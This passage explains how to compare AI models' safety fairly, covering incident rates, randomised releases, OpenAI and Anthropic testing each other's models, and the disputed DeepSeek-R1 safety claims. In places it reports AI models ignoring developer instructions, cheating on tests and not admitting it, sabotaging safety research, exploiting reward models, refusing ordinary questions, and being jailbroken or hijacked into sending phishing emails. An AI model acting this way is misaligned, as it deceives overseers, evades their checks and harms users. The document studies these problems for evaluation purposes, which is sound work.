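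Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The rate appears to fall about 2,500-fold, although the incidents are nearly the same, because the larger denominator includes so many transcripts in which a break-in was hardly possible. When comparing models, the denominator should include only runs in which the model could have caused the incident.

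Developers also differ in what they report. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. One case involved 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had written itself instructions, such as to ignore developer messages, so it could count as one incident or as 27. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI lets any employee flag a case and aims to publish straightforward ones within six business days. The company leans towards disclosure even when a case's importance is unclear. No industry-wide standard requires other developers to do the same, so a company with no reported incidents may have safer models, or it may search less and publish less.

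The following invented figures show how a product can have more reported incidents but a lower rate.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a month | 10 million | 1 million |
| Reported incidents | 60 | 15 |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 6 | 15 |

Product A has four times as many reports as product B, but its report rate is only 40% of B's. The difference in rates is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 90% interval for the ratio of A's rate to B's runs from about 0.25 to 0.64.

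Reporting habits could still reverse the result. If A's developer detects and reports 20% of incidents and B's reports 60%, the true rates are 30 per million conversations for A and 25 for B. In general, A is the safer product per conversation unless B's developer reports more than 2.5 times as large a share of its incidents. The length of conversations matters too. If the model takes five actions in a typical conversation on A and 50 on B, then A has 1.2 reported incidents per million actions and B has 0.3. A claim should therefore name its unit and explain why it suits the harm. (How the number of users affects total harm is a separate question, which a later section covers.)

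Incident rates are also hard to compare when incidents are rare. With a ratio margin of 1.5, the earlier sample-size formula implies that each product needs enough conversations to produce about 49 expected incidents. Outsiders may know of a few incidents involving a competitor's product from news reports, but they seldom know how many conversations took place or what share of incidents became public.

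### Releasing a model to a random share of users

Two products that use the same weights can have different incident rates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two models have the same weights, but anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2. If Mythos had more cyber incidents per conversation, the cause would have to be its users, their tasks or its looser safeguards.

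Random assignment removes systematic differences between the users of the two models. The developer gives the new model to a randomly chosen share of its users, keeps the others on the old one, and applies the same filters, monitoring and judge to both groups. Hong and colleagues likewise assigned novices at random to work with or without AI. An ordinary staged release does not provide this evidence. The stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* run from sandboxed research to internal and then external deployment, so the early users are employees, who are not a random sample of the company's customers.

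The denominators are the number of users assigned to each model and the number of conversations they have. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so the tester should randomise users rather than conversations and use clustered standard errors. If the old model violates a policy in 0.1% of conversations, the developer needs about 49,000 independent conversations per model for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a ratio margin of 1.5. If each user has 20 conversations and the correlation between them is 0.05, the number rises to about 96,000 conversations, or 4,800 users, per group. A popular product could reach that number quickly, but violations a thousand times rarer would require 4.8 million users per group.

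Some confounders can return after random assignment. Users who dislike the new model may leave, so the developer should count everyone in their original group and report how many left. An attacker with several accounts can find out which ones have the weaker model and use only those. People may also give a more capable model riskier work. If they would do the same after a full release, that is part of the new model's effect, but it means the trial compares the products in use rather than the models on identical tasks.

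The trial also exposes real people to a model whose safety is still in question, so developers should complete their other tests first, start with a small share of users and decide in advance what result would stop the release. They also need to set in advance when they will check for a pass, because checking every day and stopping at the first favourable result raises the chance of a false pass above 5%.

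A developer can run this kind of trial on two of its own models, but it can't assign a competitor's customers at random. It could recruit volunteers and give each one of the two companies' products, but they would know they were in a study and might avoid the requests the developer most needs to see.

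## Who can test a rival's model fairly?

A developer can't assign a competitor's customers to a trial, but it can send prompts to the competitor's model. On its own model, it can also switch off the filters, read the full reasoning and rerun an old version. Competitors rarely give outsiders this access, which limits the claims a comparison can support.

### What an outsider can see

The easiest figures to get are in the competitor's own system card, but they depend on the settings used. Digital Applied (2026) notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored about 11.5% on a difficult coding test at low effort (a setting for how much the model reasons) and 30.9% at maximum effort. Results also depend on who runs the test. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for the model known as Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluator, had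 already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, so the two testers' scores for that model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

Testing the competitor's model through its public interface solves part of this problem, because the tester can use the same prompts and judge for both models. But the tester can't see the competitor's filters. If a model violates the policy on 10% of prompts and a filter stops 70% of those responses, an outsider measures 3%. A developer whose unfiltered model also scores 3% can say that its model matches the competitor's product on this test, but not that the two models are equally safe, because the competitor's model would violate the policy more often if attackers bypassed the filter.

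Outsiders also usually lack a version of the model without refusal training. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, reports that Anthropic used such "helpful-only" versions when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks. Without one, an outsider may not be able to tell whether a competitor's model is incapable of a dangerous task or is only refusing to do it.

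In the first version of its system card for Fable 5, Anthropic described safeguards, invisible to users, that made the model less effective at helping to build competing language models. A competitor measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have recorded weakened performance without knowing it. Anthropic soon revised these safeguards, and such requests now go to an older Opus model.

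A developer can also update a model or its filters without changing the product's name. Some developers offer dated versions with fixed weights, but the filters around them can still change. A tester can reduce the problem by running both models on the same days, and can check for changes by repeating a fixed set of prompts at the end.

| Access to the competitor's model | Claim a good test could support | What the tester still can't tell |
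|---|---|---|
| Published scores | None, unless the prompts, settings and judge match | How well the competitor ran the test |
| Public interface | The two products were equally safe on the test dates | Whether the model or its filters produced the result |
| Interface with outer filters relaxed | The two models behave equally safely without those filters | How safe the products are, and what the models could do if they didn't refuse |
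| Helpful-only version and full reasoning | The two models are equally capable of a harmful task | Whether training gave either model a hidden aim |
| Weights and training data | Neither model shows signs of a particular hidden aim | How people will use the products |

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so outsiders can study it more closely than GPT-6 Astra, although they rarely get its training data. (The European Union's code of practice requires "sufficient visibility" into a reference model, a condition that a later section examines.)

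Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) suggests that testers' level of access can greatly affect what they find. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Only one team was limited to prompts, which is a very small sample, and the training data contained documents that gave the objective away. Even so, when a tester who can only prompt a model finds no problem, that may only reflect the tester's limited access.

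### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests.

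OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models through a public interface, usually with reasoning enabled. It published the results beside those for four of its own models.

| OpenAI's test | Main result | Problem for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% | The test can't separate the best models |
| Obeying standing instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 | Red-teamers had found the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI replayed them on the others |
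| Resisting jailbreaks: 60 questions in about 20 variations each | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models | Errors by the AI judge explained most of the gap |
| Answering factual questions without web search | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 answered more but made more false statements | People often use these models with web search |
| 13 agent scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, run 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average rates | OpenAI had developed almost all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models |

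The jailbreak result shows why a developer should read the responses as well as the scores. The AI judge tended to mark a response as a failure if the model redirected the request instead of bluntly refusing. For example, when a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen applicants, and the judge counted this as a successful jailbreak. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude. OpenAI found them by reading many of the failures, and then played down its own models' lead.

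Identical settings also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in one test. The models had to tutor a student in maths without giving away answers, however the student asked. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks, and OpenAI left it out to keep the conditions equal. With the message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. A business choosing a tutoring product would want to know those scores.

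OpenAI found almost no overall difference between the two companies' models in the deception scenarios. If scenarios built to make OpenAI's small models fail also make its larger ones fail, the test was harder on OpenAI's models, and the near-tie slightly understates how well they did. But this is hard to judge from 13 scenarios, because results varied strongly between them and a few outliers could dominate the average.

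Anthropic's tests covered misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation in simulated scenarios. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, and o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs or biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious but also regularly sycophantic.

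Each company reported some results that favoured its competitor, which makes those results more credible, but they do not show that any model was as safe as another. Neither company set a margin for how much the models could differ and still count as equally safe. OpenAI warned that it was not attempting an exact comparison, because it knew its own models far better and had different access to Anthropic's. OpenAI was looking for worrying tendencies, not estimating how often they would occur in real use. The results were also already dated when the companies published them on August 27, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by then.

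OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for more tests of this kind in an interview for *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025). But Briefly reports that Anthropic withdrew the special access soon after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use. A competitor can therefore end a comparison at any time, and nobody can repeat the test on the next version under the same conditions.

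The companies came close to a second exchange in 2026, The Information reported that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company interface access to the other's released models, but not to unreleased ones. Neither company would have kept the other's data. The deal reached the contract stage before the companies dropped it, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). Because the agreement covered only released models, the tests would have come too late to inform decisions about releasing them.

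### Competitors' results in system cards

Without such an exchange, readers have to rely on what developers publish, and some publish very little. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports on models from 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tests of whether a model could carry out AI research by itself. The reports from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not mention the subject, so nobody could use published results to compare a new model with theirs on this risk. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents 28 models from nine developers as trading cards, makes such gaps easier to spot.

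System cards often include competitors' scores on capability tests. For the coding table in the Fable 5 card, Anthropic copied those scores from the competitors' own cards rather than rerunning the tests, according to Digital Applied. Anthropic's own figures were mostly averages of five trials at maximum effort. Copying takes little work and lets each competitor choose settings that suit its model, but differences in settings may then explain part of any gap in scores.

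For safety, developers more often compare a model with their own earlier ones. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its handling of harmful requests and users' wellbeing. A buyer can't learn from that comparison whether Sonnet 5 is as safe as a model from OpenAI.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in detail and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not test the models itself. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* credits Anthropic with giving more information than the other two companies about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'. This praise is for the amount of information and does not show that Anthropic checked the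 figures.

CAISS also objected that outsiders could not reproduce some of the strongest results, which depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer. It criticized Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about contaminated training data and for adding the hidden safeguard described above.

The most serious criticism concerns results that got worse. In a test by AISI, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, though no one can say how much that matters without a base rate. It also blocked fewer hidden instructions and handled self-harm less well. Anthropic reported all of these results, but CAISS argues that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem industry-wide.

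### Why would these results mean the model is safe?

Even a complete set of scores needs an argument that connects it to safety, and developers often leave out that argument. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported for it. OpenAI did not explain why these results kept o3 below its "High" risk threshold, or what result would have crossed it.

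Anthropic similarly concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 fell below its threshold for stronger safeguards against biological weapons, and repeatedly pointed out that the model was less capable than Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities, so being less capable than Opus 4 doesn't by itself show that Sonnet 4 lacks them.

A model can also score low because the tester failed to get the best out of it. When other researchers reran some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. This can bias a comparison in either direction. A developer that tests its own model half-heartedly will make it look less dangerous than a competitor's, while one that knows how to get the best out of its own model may underestimate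 what the competitor's model can do.

OpenAI has addressed part of this criticism. In its guidance on outside evaluations, it accepts that the software around a model can determine whether a capability appears at all. A model may finish a long task if the software saves its progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it in a simpler setup. The guidance sets out which setup and evidence each of three kinds of claim needs. OpenAI also invites outsiders to review its methods, in addition to its models. Readers cannot learn from either step which result would have led the company to call a model unsafe.

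### Government institutes and independent evaluators

An outside body can test several companies' models in the same way and has no model of its own to sell. In July 2026, AISI gave five leading models the same cyber tasks to see whether they would cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most did not admit it when asked. CAISI has also compared Chinese and American models.

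Even a government institute may not get the same access to every model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's tests of whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested three Claude models and GPT-5, but could read the full reasoning of only the Claude models. They could compare what all four models did, but could not compare on equal terms how often each one's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

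Outside testers also depend on the voluntary cooperation of the developers whose models they test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry group of leading developers, leaves it to developers to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the assessment should go. A developer could therefore give testers more access for tests it expects to pass than for tests it expects to fail.

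Developers and testers also need protection from each other. A developer that stores the prompts from an outside test could train its next model on them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Anthropic gives outside evaluators interface access with settings that prevent the company from storing their content. Developers also worry about trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators can publish. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence, even as both companies expand their work with outside testers.

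Letting developers control publication is especially harmful to comparisons. Suppose an evaluator compares two models on ten kinds of harm. Each model does better on four, and they tie on the other two. If each developer blocks the results where its model does worse, readers will see only the two ties and may conclude that the models are equally safe. A fairer contract would let developers remove specified technical secrets, but not the scores, the number of test cases or the fact that the test took place.

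### Shared tests and a joint standards body

Shared test suites need less cooperation. Anthropic's *Petri*, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source auditing tool, uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Anyone can run it on two models and publish the result without asking either developer. But testers can still reach a competitor's model only through whatever interface is available, and developers can prepare their models for a public tool before release. A tool built by a developer may also focus on problems that developer has noticed in its own models, so testers should combine tools from several sources.

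Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a more ambitious option, an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by a government agency. The three companies, however, plan to set up their body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could give its testers equal access to all three companies' unreleased models, which an outside evaluator would struggle to negotiate alone. But if the companies control its budget and what it publishes, a finding that their models are equally safe will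 need independent confirmation.

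## What happened when release comparisons were checked?

One of the best-documented disputes over a comparative safety claim concerns DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with publicly downloadable weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Outside testers soon published alarming results. In September, *Nature* published a paper on R1 that included DeepSeek's own, much more favourable comparison. A critical US government evaluation followed about two weeks later.

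### DeepSeek's two claims

In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes R1's inherent safety as "generally at a moderate level" and "comparable to" the 2024-05-13 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek adds that an external "risk control system" raises R1's safety "to a superior standard". Neither claim includes a margin, and the second has no named reference model.

The first claim is about the model weights alone, and the second is about a deployed system. DeepSeek explains the difference in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The risk control system first compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and 11 safety rules to another model, DeepSeek-V3, whose assessment determines whether the service withdraws the answer.

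This filter protects only people who use DeepSeek's own service. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from the platform Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek advises developers who run R1 to build a similar filter, and it published the instructions it gives V3. Scientific American also reports that DeepSeek clarified details about R1's safety in response to peer reviewers' comments.

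DeepSeek tested its competitors' models with whatever filters those companies used. Its first claim therefore compares R1 without a filter to GPT-4o with one, which puts R1 at a disadvantage. Its second claim compares one deployed system with others.

### One benchmark decides the average

DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on six public benchmarks. It took four sets of scores from the HELM website and ran Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench itself. In the table, higher scores are safer. The first column of results is recalculated without HarmBench.

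| Model | Average without HarmBench | HarmBench | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.8 | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| o1 | 95.6 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 72.7 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.8 | 83.0 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 96.4 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without filter | 96.4 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| R1, with filter | 96.1 | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| R1, without filter | 96.1 | 35.0 | 85.9 |

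On the other five benchmarks, R1 and GPT-4o tie at 96.1, but all the models are within about 2 points of each other, so these tests barely distinguish between them. On HarmBench, R1 is 17 points ahead of GPT-4o with the filter and 38 points behind without it. DeepSeek gives results with and without the filter only for HarmBench, so that benchmark accounts for the whole difference between R1's two averages.

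DeepSeek acknowledges the gap on HarmBench and attributes it to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 did not refuse. But copyright can't explain the whole gap. If these questions made up a quarter of the prompts, as they usually do, and R1 without its filter failed all of them, it would still have failed 53% of the other prompts. GPT-4o would have failed at most 36% of those.

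Part of the gap comes from R1's visible reasoning. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and scored only the final answer, R1's HarmBench score without the filter rose from 35.0 to 58.0. That is still 15 points below GPT-4o. HarmBench's copyright category could account for a gap of that size, but readers would need the scores for each category to check.

DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's judge, a small model it found unreliable, with a later version of GPT-4o, so these scores are not comparable with HarmBench scores from other sources. OpenAI made both the new judge and two of the competing models, which may have helped those models slightly.

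Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models did slightly better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests. It also mentioned their weakness against jailbreaks, but it didn't distinguish between R1 with and without its filter. On the six-benchmark average, R1 beats those two models only with the filter. Without it, R1 is about 6 points behind GPT-4o and 8 behind o1.

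### DeepSeek's own questions and jailbreaks

DeepSeek also wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. The GPT-4o judge sorted each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and DeepSeek reports that its labels matched people's on more than 95% of a sample. To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The table gives the share of responses that were unsafe or refusals.

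| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Refused, direct questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
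| R1, without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

R1 without its filter was 3.2 percentage points worse than GPT-4o on direct questions. The 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 6.1 points worse, so R1 would fail a non-inferiority test even with a margin of 5 points. The correct interval is probably wider, because half the questions are translations of the other half.

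Using GPT-4o as the reference model also makes the claim sound better than it is. GPT-4o had the highest violation rate of the four competing models, and DeepSeek classes both it and unfiltered R1 as "relatively unsafe". Unfiltered R1's rate was nearly three times that of o1. Readers unfamiliar with GPT-4o's safety results would not learn this from "comparable to GPT-4o".

DeepSeek also tested models on 9,330 questions in 50 languages, and these results support its first claim better. A safe answer earned 5 points, a refusal 4 and an unsafe answer none. Unfiltered R1 got 74.2% of the possible points and GPT-4o got 75.2%. With the filter, R1's score rose to 85.9%, just below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3%.

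The first claim, that R1's inherent safety is comparable to GPT-4o's, fails under jailbreaks on DeepSeek's own figures. When jailbroken, unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek does warn in the main paper that jailbreaks can make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. But DeepSeek made no exception for jailbreaks in the claim itself.

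In the supplement, DeepSeek says open models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no filter. That can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 has the same base model as R1 and was also tested without a filter, yet its violation rate under jailbreaks was 36.4%. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3.

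R1's training may have contributed to its weakness against jailbreaks. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, but used rewards from such models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. It found that using them for longer could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the reward model. DeepSeek's paper reports no experiment testing whether more safety training would have made R1 resist jailbreaks.

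The second claim has better support. With its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of direct questions, compared with 9.0% for o1 and 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 90% interval for the difference from o1 runs from 2.5 points better to 1.5 points worse, so R1 would pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. Under jailbreaks, R1 had a lower violation rate than any competitor. But it achieved this largely by refusing to answer. It refused 27.3% of direct questions, compared with 3.6% for Claude, and DeepSeek itself considers a safe answer with a warning better than a refusal.

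### Fifty prompts from Cisco

Days after R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench and used an automated method to search for jailbreaks. They found one for every prompt, a 100% attack success rate, for less than $50 in total. Software detected refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks.

The result for R1 is clear even with only 50 prompts, because the 95% lower bound on its attack success rate is 94%. The comparison with other models is less clear. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reports 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and a reader who commented on Cisco's chart gave ChatGPT's rate as 86%.

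R1 and Llama therefore differed on only two of the 50 prompts, and chance could easily produce such a gap (an exact test gives a p-value of 0.49). Cisco emphasised that R1 was the only model that blocked none of the prompts. The same data would also support saying that R1 and Llama, one of the best-known American open models, were about equally vulnerable to this attack.

Cisco did not say in its post which size of R1 it tested or whether it used DeepSeek's own service. It set the temperature to 0 to make the results reproducible. DeepSeek avoids that setting in its own evaluations because it makes reasoning models repeat themselves and makes their results less stable. These details are unlikely to explain a rate of 100%, but they matter to anyone who wants to repeat the comparison.

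Cisco's test did not compare versions of R1 trained in different ways, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's cheap training methods compromised the model's safety, as Cisco suggested they might have. Training a model to reason does not necessarily make it this vulnerable, since o1-preview, which did best in the test, is also a reasoning model.

### Ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini

Also in January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues gave 1,260 harmful requests to a version of R1 and a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini (*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Software wrote the requests, three for each combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (12.0%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%).

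For this test, Arrieta and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 because their computers could not run the full 671-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's paper. DeepSeek had made this version by training a Llama model on R1's outputs. Its results are weak evidence about the full R1, which had different training and different weights.

The two models also had different protection. OpenAI's service blocked 565 requests (44.8%), apparently before they reached o3-mini, and Arrieta and colleagues counted these as safe. The same team had reported such blocking in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025). R1 ran on the researchers' own server with no filter. The researchers acknowledge that they were therefore comparing a small model on its own with a deployed system.

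The filter may not explain the whole difference. o3-mini gave unsafe answers to 15 of the 695 requests that reached it, or 2.2%. To match R1's total, it would have had to give unsafe answers to 136 of the blocked requests, or 24%. That is possible if OpenAI's filter caught the requests that o3-mini handled worst, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

A fairer test of DeepSeek's claim uses the team's earlier results for GPT-4o, from before OpenAI's service blocked requests in this way. On the same requests, the AI judge flagged 79 answers from GPT-4o and 161 from the 70-billion-parameter version of R1. R1's rate of flagged answers was 6.5 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from 4.6 to 8.4. People had not yet checked these labels, and the team never checked answers that the judge called safe.

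The mix of requests also affected the result. A third of the requests used slang or uncommon dialects, and R1 gave unsafe answers to about 3% of those and 17% of the rest. A test with more of them would have made R1 look much safer.

### The US government's evaluation

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so jailbreaks still worked on DeepSeek's models more than six months after Cisco's test.

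TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights rather than through the developers' services. This can be true only of the open models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. The comparison is therefore suited to claims about attackers who download DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's own service, which has a filter, might have done much better.

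CAISI's reference models were also much newer than the ones DeepSeek used. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year after the version of GPT-4o that DeepSeek chose. R1 could be as safe as the older model and far less safe than the newer one, so the two claims don't directly contradict each other.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which DeepSeek's safety report does not cover. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. That ratio doesn't show how often hijacking succeeded, because it could be 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in one set of tests, agents built on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, and those built on the leading US model sent none.

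CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to succeed. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". That interest is a reason to look for independent confirmation of CAISI's findings, which DeepSeek's own jailbreak results partly provide.

### How much of the conflict remains

Most of the conflict between DeepSeek's results for R1 and those of CAISI and Cisco disappears when the comparison is limited to the unfiltered model under jailbreaks. With DeepSeek's questions and judge, R1's violation rate under jailbreaks is 4.3% with the filter and 85.9% without it. With neither the filter nor jailbreaks, the rate is 25.2%. Removing the filter and adding jailbreaks each change the rate by more than the gap between 85.9% and the 94% and 100% that CAISI and Cisco found.

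The strength of the attack also affects how large the gap between models looks. Under DeepSeek's fixed templates, R1's violation rate was 55 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. If the reader's figure of 86% for ChatGPT is right and refers to GPT-4o, the gap in Cisco's test was only 14 points. Cisco's method worked on most models, which left little room for differences between them.

Models may differ little in safety when attackers can retrain them. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that the safeguards of R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku were all easy to remove this way. GPT-4o and R1 are comparable against such attackers only because neither offers much protection. But OpenAI can still monitor the people who retrain GPT-4o on its servers.

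The main unresolved question is whether DeepSeek's filter would stop an attacker who studied it, because DeepSeek tested it with templates written in advance. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher calls the evaluation thorough but objects that all of it was static, whereas real attackers look for new methods. The filter's first step may be easy to evade, because V3 only reviews requests that contain a keyword on the list.

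An outside tester could settle some of these doubts by first repeating one of DeepSeek's own tests. CAISI later did this in a capability evaluation. Before comparing DeepSeek V4 with US models, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark to rule out errors in its own setup. V4 still did worse in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's, but the check made it less likely that a simple configuration error was the reason. A safety evaluation could begin the same way, with DeepSeek's 1,120 questions and the same judge.

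The checks support a narrower version of DeepSeek's claims. On DeepSeek's own questions, its hosted service was about as safe as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it resisted known jailbreaks. The downloaded R1 was slightly worse than GPT-4o on direct questions and far worse under jailbreaks. A company that read "comparable to GPT-4o" and installed R1 without a filter would have been much less protected than it expected.

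### Llama 2 and the choice of policy

An earlier comparison shows that a test can be large enough and still favour the developer's model. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it reported that the chat versions had violation rates comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT and several open models. Meta based this on about 2,000 adversarial prompts (1,351 single messages and 623 longer conversations). Three people rated each response from 1 to 5, and Meta counted a response as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2.

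The raters agreed well on Llama 2's responses, averaging 0.92 on Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does. If two models each had a violation rate of 5%, a test of this size would give a 90% interval for the difference of about 1.1 points either way, narrow enough for a margin of 2 points. Meta reported 95% intervals of 1 to 2 points for its separate comparison of helpfulness, which used about 4,000 prompts.

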